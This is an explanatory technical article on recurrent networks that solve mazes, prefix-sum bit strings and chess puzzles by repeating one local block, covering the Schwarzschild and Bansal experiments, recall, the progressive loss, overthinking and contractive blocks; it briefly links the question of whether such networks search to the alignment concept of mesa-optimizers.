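# How recurrent networks solve mazes, graphs and puzzles by repeating a local rule

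## Local update rules and the problems they are asked to solve

Some neural networks solve a problem by repeatedly applying one small group of layers, called the recurrent block. Each application is called an iteration. In the networks discussed here, one iteration gives each cell of a grid, or each node of a graph, information only from its near surroundings. Yet after enough iterations such a network can mark the route through a whole maze, and if it runs for longer it can solve bigger mazes than any in its training data. According to a University of Maryland project page, a network trained on 9×9 mazes solved 201×201 mazes, using orders of magnitude more computation.

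Programmers have had exact methods for mazes and shortest routes since the 1950s, so solving them doesn't require a neural network. Researchers use these problems to study whether training on examples can produce such a method, and what the network is doing when it appears to have one.

### A flood that spreads one cell a round

A local update rule sets a cell's new state from its own state and the states of nearby cells, and every cell uses the same rule. A simple example is water flooding a maze drawn on a grid. Each open cell is either wet or dry, and only the start cell is wet at first. Walls stay dry. In each round, all the open cells update at once, and a cell is wet if it or any of its four neighbours was wet in the previous round. The water spreads one cell per round, including into dead ends, until it has wet every open cell that can be reached from the start.

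John von Neumann and others began studying local update rules in the 1940s through cellular automata, which are regular grids of cells that all update together, each from its own neighbourhood. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review of neural cellular automata, writes the update as s(i, t+1) = R[N(s(i, t))], where the next state of cell i is the result of applying the rule R to the present states in its neighbourhood N. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell has two possible states and a 3×3 neighbourhood.

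*Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) points out that the size of the neighbourhood limits how fast information can cross the grid. If a rule reaches one cell in each direction, a goal forty steps away cannot affect the start cell before round forty.

The flood gives more than a map of what is reachable, because the round in which a cell first gets wet is also its distance from the start. To recover a shortest route, begin at the goal, step to a neighbour that got wet one round earlier, and repeat until the start. This too is a local rule: a cell joins the route if a neighbour that got wet one round after it is already on the route. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, wrote both passes by hand into the weights of a network. Their version starts a flood at each end, which halves the number of rounds, and keeps a counter on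 each tile of how long it has been under water. The route then grows outwards from the place where the floods meet. (Where steps differ in cost, each cell can hold a cost estimate instead of wet or dry, and repeated Bellman updates do the work of the flood.)

Some textbook methods are hard to express as local rules. Depth-first search follows one corridor until it gets stuck, then returns to the last branch it left unexplored. Earle and colleagues also built a network that does this, but it had to take a maximum over the entire maze to detect that the current corridor had ended, and a minimum over the entire maze to find the tile from which to resume. A cell cannot get either value from its neighbours in a single round.

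### Mazes as graphs

A maze solver needs to know only which places connect, and a drawing of the maze contains more than that. A graph records just the connections, as a set of nodes with an edge between two nodes wherever a walker can step from one to the other. The example graph has seven nodes.

```
S --- A --- B --- G
      |     |
      C     |
      |     |
      D . . E
```

The graph's six edges are S–A, A–B, B–G, A–C, C–D and B–E. S is the start, G is the goal, and every edge counts as one step, whatever its length in the drawing. The dots show an extra edge, D–E, which is only in the looped version of the graph.

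Without D–E the graph is a tree, which means that it hangs together and has no loops. In a tree exactly one route joins any two nodes, if the walker never doubles back. From S to G that route is S–A–B–G, and the branches through C and E lead nowhere. A tree also has exactly one edge fewer than it has nodes, so there is no slack in it. Take away any edge and the graph falls into two pieces. Add any edge and a loop appears, since the two nodes it joins already had a route between them. D and E, for instance, already had D–C–A–B–E, and the new edge closes that route into a loop. Two routes then lead from S to G: the old one of three steps, and S–A–C–D–E–B–G, which takes six. (The loop has five edges. Loops on a square grid always have an even number, so the example is a graph and not a picture of a grid maze, but nothing in the argument depends on this.)

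The flood runs the same way on the tree and on the looped version. A gets wet in round 1, B and C in round 2, and G, E and D in round 3. D and E are both already wet by the time water could cross between them. Tracing back from G gives B, A and S in both cases. Other local rules are more affected by loops, including dead-end filling, which researchers have approximately recovered from one maze network.

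Loops matter because the first maze networks were trained only on mazes without them. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, made the standard mazes by using a randomized depth-first search to find a spanning tree (a tree that touches every node) of a square grid graph, then choosing two nodes at random as the ends. They drew each node and each edge of the tree as a white cell and everything else as wall, so a 5×5 grid of nodes becomes a 9×9 maze in which 49 of the 81 cells are open (25 nodes plus 24 edges). The training target is an image of the same maze with the cells of the one correct route marked. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, observe that earlier work trained and tested only on loop-free mazes whose start has a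 single open neighbour. They varied both conditions, and controlled loops through percolation, the probability with which the generator opens further walls of a loop-free maze.

Whether a cell lies on the route depends on the whole maze. In the looped version, C is off the shortest route when the passage A–B is open, but on the only route when A–B is closed. C's two neighbours are A and D in both cases, so a rule that reads the original maze once, one step in each direction, must give C the same label both times and get one of them wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from further away, which takes more rounds to reach C.

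Another test is the prefix-sum task, in which the input is a string of bits and each output bit records whether the number of ones up to that position is odd. For example, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The last output bit depends on every input bit, but a very small rule can solve the task by working along the string and combining each input bit with the previous output bit. The same collection includes chess puzzles, in which the network has to mark the squares where the best move starts and ends. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* that the process learned for chess is much harder to match to any known algorithm.

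### Convolution and message passing

On a grid, the usual way to apply one rule everywhere is convolution. A convolutional layer holds several numbers, called channels, for each pixel of an image. It computes each new number at a pixel by multiplying the old numbers in a small window around that pixel, often 3×3, by weights, adding the results and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The weights are the same at every pixel. One such layer can compute a step of the flood. Let one channel be 1 for wet cells and another be 1 for open cells, and let W be the number of wet cells among a cell and its four direct neighbours. The cell's new state is 1 if W + 5 × open is greater than 5, and 0 otherwise. A wall cell's total is at most 5, while an open cell's total exceeds 5 whenever W is at least 1. More generally, according to *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, a convolutional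 network with enough capacity can approximate the rule of any cellular automaton.

Nodes of a graph have no left or right, and some have more neighbours than others, so a window with fixed positions cannot be used. Graph networks use message passing instead. In the version from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), each node v first collects a message m(v), which is the sum of M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)) over its neighbours w, where h is a node's current state and e describes the edge. The node then changes its state to U(h(v), m(v)). M and U are small learned functions, and every node uses the same ones. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, since neither depends on the order of the neighbours. For the flood, M passes on the neighbour's state, the node takes the maximum, and U makes the node wet if it was already wet or the maximum is 1. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*,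 Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) train networks on this task, with the rule that a node counts as reached if any neighbour was.

M and U are not tied to any particular node, so one trained network can run on graphs of different sizes and shapes. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) attributes this to the reuse of the same functions at every node and edge. The algorithm can still limit the size of the graph. Simple flooding needs no node labels, so in principle it works on graphs of any size. The version of breadth-first search in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) needs a unique label for every node, so with l bits per label the graph can have at most about 2^l nodes.

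### Fixed depth and repeated blocks

An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers and runs each one once per problem. If the layers are local, that number limits how far information can travel. In the example graph, S and G are three steps apart, so two rounds of message passing cannot carry anything from S to G. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) proves a different kind of limit, which also depends on width, the amount each node can store. In the worst case, a message-passing network cannot approximate shortest paths to within a constant factor unless its depth times the square root of its width grows roughly as fast as the square root of the number of nodes. At constant width, four times as many nodes therefore require about twice the depth.

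A network that repeats one block has no fixed computation budget because every iteration uses the same weights. It can run for thirty iterations or three thousand without new parameters or further training. *DART* (2026), a paper on training such networks, states that they suit tasks that get harder after training because the depth of the computation can increase with the difficulty of the input.

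How many iterations a problem needs depends more on distance than on the number of nodes. In the graph benchmark that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi use, random graphs of 800 nodes are only about four steps deep on average. The mazes they added are 35 to 403 steps deep. Experiments must separately test whether a block trained for only 20 or 30 iterations still computes the right thing at iteration 400.

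### Search, or the look of search

A maze network produces an output at every iteration. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the fourth output shows two routes leading away from the start, and by the seventh only the correct path is left. Earle and colleagues show a trained network that first activates every open tile, then strengthens the tiles between source and target while the others fade. From these pictures alone, one could reasonably conclude that the network tries out routes and rejects the bad ones.

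The flood finds shortest routes, and its frames would look like exploration, but no cell ever compares two routes and no list of candidates exists anywhere. It is therefore unclear whether the flood is really a search, even though its textbook name is breadth-first search. The same question arises when a network solves a global problem by local updates, since it may be searching for a solution or following a simple rule that only looks like search. The answer depends partly on which rule the network has learned, which is an empirical question, and partly on what one requires of a search, on which definitions differ.

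Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, care about the answer because it bears on whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced this term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process towards some objective. Training produces this objective without anyone specifying it, and it may match the intended one on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in without optimizing anything, and a network could likewise solve every maze it is given without running a search. Determining whether it searches therefore requires evidence about what the block computes at each iteration, not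 only correct solutions.

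## Networks that repeat one block, and what running them longer does

What a repeated block learns to compute depends on its architecture and training objective. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a simple version of both in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, and most later maze networks are modifications of that design. They trained recurrent networks on small problems, ran them for extra iterations on larger ones, and compared them with feed-forward networks of the same depth.

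### Encoder, block and head

The network has three parts. The encoder p is a single convolutional layer that turns the problem into a first state, with a fixed number of channels at every position. The recurrent block r turns a state into a new state of the same shape, and because the shape stays the same, the output can go straight back in as input. The head h is three more convolutional layers, which turn the final state into an answer. For a problem x and m iterations, the whole network is

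f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

where r^m stands for r applied m times. With m = 3 the output is h(r(r(r(p(x))))). Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, his dissertation on these networks, notes that the weights of r define one call of the function, which makes them independent of m.

The block has four convolutional layers, grouped in pairs. A shortcut (a "residual" connection) adds each pair's input to its output, so the pair only has to compute a change to the state. For bit strings, the filters are three positions wide and each position has 120 channels. Each layer has 3 × 120 × 120 = 43,200 weights, so the block has 172,800, whether it runs ten times or a thousand. In the feed-forward networks used for comparison, every block has its own weights, and ten blocks have about 1.7 million.

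Effective depth is the number of layers the data passes through, counting a repeated layer each time it runs. Here it is 1 + 4m + 3, or 4m + 4, for m iterations. Ten iterations give an effective depth of 44, and twenty give 84.

At each position the head outputs two numbers, one for each possible label: 0 or 1 in a bit string, off or on the route in a maze. The training loss treats every position as its own small classification problem and averages the results. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write it out for n positions as

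loss = −(1/n) Σ log( e^ŷ(i, yᵢ) / (e^ŷ(i, 0) + e^ŷ(i, 1)) )

where the sum runs over positions i, ŷ(i, 0) and ŷ(i, 1) are the two numbers at position i, and yᵢ is the correct label. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Schwarzschild and colleagues computed this loss only on the output after the last training iteration. Their training therefore put no constraint on the state at iteration three, say, and gave no reward for finishing early.

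### Four positions per iteration

A filter three positions wide computes the new numbers at position i from the old numbers at i−1, i and i+1. Two such layers in a row reach from i−2 to i+2, and L layers reach L positions in each direction. The shortcuts don't extend this reach, since they add a position's old numbers back to the same position. One iteration has four layers, so it carries information at most four positions. With the encoder and the head included, an output after m iterations can depend on inputs up to 4m + 4 positions away, which equals the effective depth.

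In the prefix-sum task the last output bit depends on the first input bit, n − 1 positions away. A network cannot get every string of length n right unless 4m + 4 is at least n − 1, which requires at least seven iterations for 32 bits, nine for 40 and 127 for 512. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw this limit in practice. They could fit N-bit training strings using fewer than N layers only with dilated filters, which skip positions and so span a longer stretch with the same number of weights. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) count this among the limitations of such networks, because distant parts of a problem can influence each other only through iteration.

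In a maze, the limit on how far information travels per iteration is measured in pixels. The released images draw each maze cell as a 2×2 square of pixels, so an iteration covers two cells. Walls don't block information, because the filters process black and white pixels alike, and the whole image comes within reach after fairly few iterations. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, give the number of layers needed as eight for a 9×9 maze and twelve for a 13×13 maze. Those counts match one pixel per cell; at two pixels per cell they would be 17 and 25. But accuracy kept rising well beyond those depths.

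A likely reason is that routes wind, so the route through a 13×13 maze can in principle be 97 cells long. A rule that follows corridors, as the flood does, needs time proportional to their length. The network must be able to see the whole maze to solve it, but tracing the route can take much longer.

### Three tasks with easy and hard versions

For prefix sums, Schwarzschild and colleagues generated 10,000 random bit strings for each length. They trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them mainly on 40-bit and 44-bit strings. A string counts as solved only if every output bit is right.

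For mazes, they trained on 50,000 examples of size 9×9 and tested on 10,000 of size 13×13, again requiring every pixel to be right. They padded all the mazes to 32×32 pixels, the exact size of a 13×13 maze with its border, so the test mazes were larger than the training mazes but the images were the same size.

The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free online chess server. Lichess used the chess engine Stockfish to search 200 million games for positions with a unique best sequence of moves. The input to the network is an 8×8 board with twelve channels, one for each type and colour of piece. The encoding omits castling rights and en passant captures. The network scores each square, and the researchers take the two squares with the highest scores as the start and end of its move.

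Chess boards are all the same size, so difficulty is measured by the puzzle's rating on Lichess instead. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. The puzzle's rating goes up when a player fails and down when a player succeeds, until it levels off. The training set is 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test set is 100,000 rated above that. Researchers still use all three tasks to compare new designs, as in *NeuralSolver* (2024).

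### What extra iterations add

Before adding any iterations, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the two kinds of network at their training depth. They trained both on the easy problems and tested them on the harder ones.

| Test problems | Effective depth | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit strings | 40 | 25% | 22% |
| 40-bit strings | 44 | 31% | 25% |
| 40-bit strings | 48 | 35% | 23% |
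| 13×13 mazes | 20 | 13% | 8% |
| 13×13 mazes | 28 | 20% | 15% |
| 13×13 mazes | 44 | 30% | 23% |

The recurrent networks are slightly ahead, and their lead grows when they run for more iterations. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with ten iterations got over 90% of harder strings right when given up to sixteen. Networks trained with twenty iterations solved about half of the large mazes with twenty iterations and over 70% with twenty-five.

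The prefix-sum results suggest that the extra layers do more than extend the reach. All three depths in the table already span a 40-bit string, and a feed-forward network of 68 layers has the same reach as sixteen iterations of the block but does far worse. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44, and neither came from the deepest network.

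Feed-forward networks also have the capacity for the larger problems. When the researchers trained them directly on the harder data, both kinds of network scored above 99% on prefix sums and above 97% on mazes. Reusing the weights improves generalization from small problems to large ones. A block that has to be useful at its second, fifth and tenth application has a fair chance of being useful at its fifteenth, whereas a feed-forward network would need a fifteenth block to be trained.

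Training on prefix sums was unstable, and the researchers kept only the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training data. The averages therefore cover only successful runs, and a typical attempt may do worse.

### A sweep along the string

For prefix sums, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network on 32-bit strings and plotted its output after each iteration on a 40-bit string. The output settles from the start of the string to the end, and the last bits become correct only at iteration eleven. The researchers compare this to the obvious program for the task, which goes from the first bit to the last and keeps a running total.

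Several of the accuracy figures make sense if the network works this way. Solving 40 bits in eleven iterations means covering a little under four bits per iteration, close to the speed limit. A sweep would also explain why scores jump so sharply, because an all-or-nothing measure stays low until the sweep reaches the end of the string. In the reverse experiment, networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four.

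The order in which the bits settle is only limited evidence of how the network computes them, however. Output bit i depends on input bit 1, so no network with these filters can reliably get it right before roughly iteration i/4. The plots show that the network didn't leave the whole string undecided until the final iteration, but at least two mechanisms would settle the string from the front. The network might move one running total down the string, or every position might keep combining its own input bit with the current value of its left neighbour. In the second case, after k rounds each position holds the parity of the last k + 1 bits up to its own (whether the number of ones among them is odd), which is correct for the first k + 1 positions and possibly wrong for the rest.

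Bansal and colleagues also intervened on a later version of the block, which reads the original problem at every iteration. They let it finish a 48-bit string, flipped a single input bit after 50 iterations, and measured how long the output took to become correct again. The recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit's position moved toward the end of the string. A sweep would produce this pattern, because flipping bit i reverses every output from i to the end, so a flip near the end leaves few outputs to correct. The speed limit again accounts for part of the result, since no network with short filters could correct the last bit much sooner.

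Much faster methods exist if distant positions can communicate directly. The tree-shaped method adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, reaching the total after about log₂ n rounds. A similar method gives the parity of every prefix. Each position adds the value one place to its left in the first round, two places in the second, then four, then eight, keeping only whether the sum is odd. Starting from 1, 0, 1, 1, the first round gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and the second gives 1, 1, 0, 1, which is correct. For 512 bits this takes nine rounds, and in the ninth each position reads a value 256 places away. Filters of width three move information only one place per layer, so that round alone would take 256 layers. All nine rounds would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 layers, so this method has no advantage over the sweep on this architecture.

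*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) describes a network that combines its inputs in a tree. It applies one learned operation to neighbouring pairs, which halves the sequence, and repeats this with the same weights until a single state remains. After training on lengths 1 to 40, it scored 100% on parity for lengths 41 to 500. It gives one answer for the whole string, not one for each prefix, and its designers built in the long-range links, so it didn't have to learn them. A conventional recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time also scored 100% on parity in the paper's tests, so on this task the tree reduces the number of sequential steps but doesn't improve accuracy.

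### Why chess is the weak case

The recurrent networks also beat the feed-forward ones on chess, scoring 92% against 84% on new puzzles of the training difficulty. On harder puzzles, a plot in Schwarzschild's dissertation shows the recurrent networks scoring between about 74% and 75%, and feed-forward networks of comparable depth between about 61% and 69%. Almost all of that lead is already present at the training depth, and going from 20 to 24 iterations adds less than one percentage point.

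He also plots accuracy on four bands of still harder puzzles. Accuracy drops from about 61% in the easiest band to about 46% in the hardest, and going from 20 to 28 iterations changes it by at most about one percentage point within each band. Sharing weights clearly helps on chess, but the evidence that running for longer helps is weak. On prefix sums, by contrast, a few more iterations recovered most of the accuracy lost on a longer string.

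Part of the explanation is that the board is always the same size. Opposite edges are seven squares apart, and a single iteration, together with the encoder and the head, already reaches eight squares, so later iterations aren't needed to bring in distant information. They would have to do something else, such as work through replies to a move. The ratings are a poor guide to how much of that work a puzzle requires, because a puzzle can get a high rating for having a long solution or for having a correct first move that looks unnatural to people. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that higher-rated puzzles need more computation, but acknowledge that the ratings may be weak substitutes for algorithmic complexity.

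Bear and colleagues trained a redesigned recurrent network on the same puzzles and seem to have hit the same limit. They observe that the networks don't reach 100% even on the training puzzles, so falling short on harder ones is unsurprising. They do not determine the cause.

The intermediate outputs don't reveal a rule either. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' example, with Black to move, the scores are equal on every square at iteration one and look unchanged through iteration fourteen. At iteration fifteen, several squares stand out. The researchers interpret this as the network considering several rook moves and a queen check before it settles on the rook and then on where to move it.

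That reading implies that the network is searching, and the plots are not enough evidence for it. The head scores each square separately, so high scores on four squares could represent candidate moves or uncertainty about which squares to mark. The flat outputs up to iteration fourteen are also ambiguous, because the head was trained on the state after the last iteration and may be unable to decode information in earlier states.

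No published study appears to have worked out what this chess network computes. Researchers have studied the internals of other chess networks, and the survey in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) covers work on AlphaZero, Chess-GPT, Leela and Maia-3. It reports that Jenner and colleagues found a learned look-ahead computation in Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some puzzles Leela's middle layers compute the correct move but its final output is a different one. These findings show that a network can learn look-ahead in chess, but Leela uses attention, which links distant squares directly, so they don't show that a repeated local block learns it too.

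### Choosing when to stop

For all of these accuracy figures, Schwarzschild and colleagues took the output from the iteration with the highest confidence, averaged over the positions, rather than from the last iteration. A network could therefore score well even if later iterations corrupted its solution. In their maze example, a few pixels of the correct output have flipped by iteration nine. On problems of the training size, extra iterations lowered accuracy by only a few tenths of a percent, but the tests on larger problems went just a handful of iterations past the training depth.

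The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. Bansal and colleagues found that networks of this design solved 0% of 512-bit strings, even in wider versions and with the same confidence rule. Their own networks, which added recall and a progressive loss, solved over 97%.

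## Training a block that can be repeated thousands of times

Overthinking is the loss of accuracy that sets in when a network runs for many more iterations than it did in training. It differs from failing on a large problem because the network can lose answers it has already found. Bansal and colleagues gave 24-bit strings to networks trained on 32-bit strings. Networks of the 2021 design solved the shorter strings in fewer iterations, then lost accuracy as they kept running.

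Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, measured how suddenly accuracy can drop after the iteration used in training. They trained looped transformers, whose recurrent block uses attention instead of convolution, to simulate a small machine that reads 32 symbols and changes state at each one. The training loss covered only the final answer, at iteration 32, so it did not depend on what the block would do after that. The networks got every test case right at iteration 32, but only 61% at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64. The test inputs were the same throughout, so the extra iterations alone caused the drop.

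Some language models with repeated blocks have the same weakness. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four iterations, drops from 60.5% to 58.0% when it runs for six. The accuracy of another model, Huginn, levels off without dropping.

Bansal and colleagues suspected two causes and designed a remedy for each. The state might gradually lose information about the problem, and the block might learn behaviour tied to particular iterations.

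### Recall

In the 2021 design, the problem x enters only once, through the encoder. After that, the network's only record of the maze is the state φ, which every iteration overwrites. Recall feeds the problem back in at each iteration, so the new state is r([φ, x]), where [φ, x] concatenates the channels of the state and the problem at every position. For mazes, the state has 128 channels and the problem has three colour channels. An extra convolutional layer reduces the combined 131 channels back to 128.

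Suppose the state is a single number s, and each iteration replaces s with s/2. Every starting value shrinks towards 0, so the state eventually loses all information about the problem. With recall, the rule could be s/2 + x, where x represents the problem. The state then approaches 2x from any starting value. If x is 3, a start at 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and a start at 100 gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, with both sequences approaching 6.

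Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves something similar for networks in general. A fixed point is a state s that another iteration f leaves unchanged. Without recall, this means f(s) = s, which has as many equations as unknowns. For almost all weights, its solutions are isolated points that don't depend on the problem, so the problem can only determine which of them the state ends up at. With recall, the equation becomes f(s, x) = s, and its solutions can move as the problem x changes. The proof assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't strictly cover the maze networks, whose ReLU layers have a kink at zero.

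In Labovich's experiments, small looped transformers without recall scored 0% on 512-bit strings in every configuration. They did better on chess and sudoku, where the test problems are the same size as the training problems. Labovich argues that the fixed points depend on the size of the state, so what a network learns about them at 32 bits is largely useless at 512.

The extra layer also lets information travel five positions per iteration instead of four, so an output's reach after m iterations increases from 4m + 4 to 5m + 4. A 512-bit string therefore needs at least 102 iterations instead of 127, which is still over three times as many as the network runs in training.

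### The progressive loss

The second remedy changes the training procedure. Let m be the largest number of iterations in training, which was 30 in the main experiments. For each batch of problems, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick n at random from 0 to m − 1, then pick k at random from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n iterations from the encoder's output and keep the resulting state. Don't track gradients, the derivatives that determine how training changes each weight.
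3. Run k more iterations from that state, this time with gradients, and compute the loss on the output. This is the progressive loss.
4. Go back to the encoder's output, run all m iterations with gradients, and compute the ordinary loss.
5. Add the two, with weight α on the progressive loss and 1 − α on the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

If n is 12 and k is 7, the block has to turn the state from iteration 12 into a correct answer by iteration 19. The progressive loss adjusts the weights only for what they do in iterations 13 to 19, treating the state from iteration 12 as fixed. Because n and k change in the next batch, an operation that is useful only on iteration 5, or a schedule that completes the answer exactly at iteration 30, no longer reliably lowers the loss.

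With m = 30, the stretch with gradients lasts 8.25 iterations and ends at iteration 22.75, on average. About one in six stretches ends by iteration 15, so finishing early also lowers the training loss.

The block could still keep a count of iterations in its state under this procedure, because the state at iteration n comes from n applications of the same block. Bansal and colleagues write that the procedure removes information about how many iterations have passed, which seems too strong. The random numbers do make a count much less useful, because it no longer indicates when the answer is due. They also never add up to more than 30, so training doesn't test whether an answer persists beyond 30 iterations.

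The best α in a coarse search was 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for prefix sums. An α of 1 drops the ordinary loss altogether.

### Results with and without each remedy

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with each combination of the two remedies. The table gives the highest average accuracy each combination reached at any iteration.

| Recall | Progressive loss | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
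|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| No | Yes | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Yes | No | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The averages leave out networks that scored below 99% on their training data. This removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of all the chess networks, so the method is less dependable than the table suggests.

On prefix sums, recall accounts for almost all of the accuracy, and the progressive loss mainly adds speed. With both, the networks need about 200 iterations, twice the minimum. With recall alone, they take about twice as long, and their accuracy peaks at iteration 466, a pace of 1.1 bits per iteration. The ordinary loss requires the same pace, 32 bits in 30 iterations, and doesn't reward a faster one because it scores the output only at iteration 30.

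The progressive loss matters more on mazes. Without it, the average is 83% with an error margin of 15 points. The margin falls to less than one point when the progressive loss is used, so it makes training more consistent as well as more successful.

The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464 and none had more than seven. The rule therefore still works almost everywhere in these mazes. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations. (The figure's caption gives 10,000, but only 20,000 fits its count of 100,004 layers.)

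Accuracy on chess rises by about four points, and either remedy alone provides most of that gain. With both, accuracy holds up as the iterations continue, whereas the other recurrent networks become much less accurate after about 70. These results offer little evidence that the extra iterations find better moves.

A simpler way to reward early answers is to compute a loss at every iteration and give the later losses more weight. In preliminary tests by Bansal and colleagues, networks trained this way solved 72% of 512-bit strings, 94% of 33×33 mazes and none of the 59×59 mazes.

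### Interrupting the computation

If the block has learned a rule that works from any state, damage to the state should delay the answer but not change it. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes by disturbing the features, the numbers that make up the state. They added random noise after the first iteration, or set all the features to zero. They also replaced the features with those from 50 iterations on a different maze, while still feeding in the original maze. Networks without recall scored 0% after each of these changes. The table gives the average number of iterations that networks with recall took to reach the solution, with their accuracy in brackets.

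| Disturbance | Recall only | Recall and progressive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 (100%) | 22.1 (100%) |
| Noise added | 35.7 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) |
| Features set to zero | 35.0 (96%) | 22.5 (100%) |
| Features from another maze | 33.9 (97%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Setting the features to zero wipes out the encoder's output. A network with both remedies takes hardly any longer to solve the maze from this blank state than in an undisturbed run, so recall must supply all the information required. A network with recall alone takes about 50% longer, which suggests that it still relies on its usual starting state. The network also recovers when the features are set to zero after iteration 50, when it has already solved the maze.

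Starting from another maze's solution takes longer than starting from a blank state, 28.8 iterations compared with 22.5. The old route evidently affects the computation, and the block has to remove it before it can find the right one. Success from another maze's solution is stronger evidence than success from a blank state, because it shows that the block can correct a state that already holds a wrong answer.

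Two further tests changed the problem without changing the state. After 50 iterations, Bansal and colleagues moved the goal two steps closer to the start, and networks with recall corrected the route within very few iterations. Only the end of the route had to change, so the speed suggests that the block repaired the existing answer instead of starting over. In the bit-flip experiment on prefix sums, flips near the end of the string took the least time to repair, which also fits this explanation.

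These tests show that the rule can be restarted, but they don't identify the rule, because many different rules could pass. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) notes the same limit in its own criteria for safe extra iterations, one of which is that the answer stops changing.

Zhou and colleagues found that a pixel in a maze network can have the right label before its state is ready for its neighbours to use. They tested a released network that never loses a maze once it has solved it. When they froze each pixel's state at the iteration when its answer arrived, the network solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved all of them when they froze each pixel four iterations later.

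### Keeping the state from growing

Recall gives the block the problem again at every step, but it doesn't limit the size of the state. Suppose the state is a single number s, the input is x, and each step replaces s with 1.1s + x. From almost any starting value, s grows without bound, even though x is added every time. *Parcae* (2026), a paper on looped language models, points out that recall by stacking has this weakness because nothing bounds the weights that multiply the old state.

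Bear and colleagues measured the spectral norm of each layer in the block, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. In 30 trained prefix-sum networks with recall, most of the norms were above 1. Any resulting growth can go unnoticed over 30 training iterations and then overflow the computer's number format during a long run.

Their redesigned network makes the block a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different states for the same problem always brings them closer together. This requires three changes.

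- The network divides the weights of each layer that acts on the state by slightly more than their spectral norm.
- The shortcuts used to add the old state to a layer pair's output, which can stretch differences even if the layers don't. The new ones take a weighted average, (1 − γ) × old + γ × new, where training sets γ between 0 and 1 for each channel.
- The problem goes through a separate layer before the network adds it to the state. This layer needs no limit, since the same amount goes into both states and cancels out of the difference.

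By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any starting state. A network that repeats a contraction is therefore guaranteed to be restartable, up to rounding error, whereas Bansal and colleagues had to show by experiment that theirs was.

Too strong a contraction would stop the network from solving large problems. Information about the first bit needs about 100 iterations to cross a 512-bit string. If each iteration multiplies differences by 0.9, only about 0.003% of the original difference remains after 100 iterations. With a factor of 0.99, about 37% remains. Bear and colleagues therefore keep the factor just below 1.

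With 32 channels, 28 of Bear and colleagues' 30 training runs passed 90% on 512-bit strings, against 2 of 30 for the earlier recall design. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older design, because Bansal and colleagues used 400 channels for it. A network that is guaranteed to settle can still settle on a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained on 9×9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so they trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33.

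Contraction isn't necessary for stability either. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that none of the looped blocks it studied is a contraction in this strict sense. It also cites a proof that feed-forward networks can approximate contractive recurrent ones, which suggests that a strictly contractive block loses some of the benefit of repetition.

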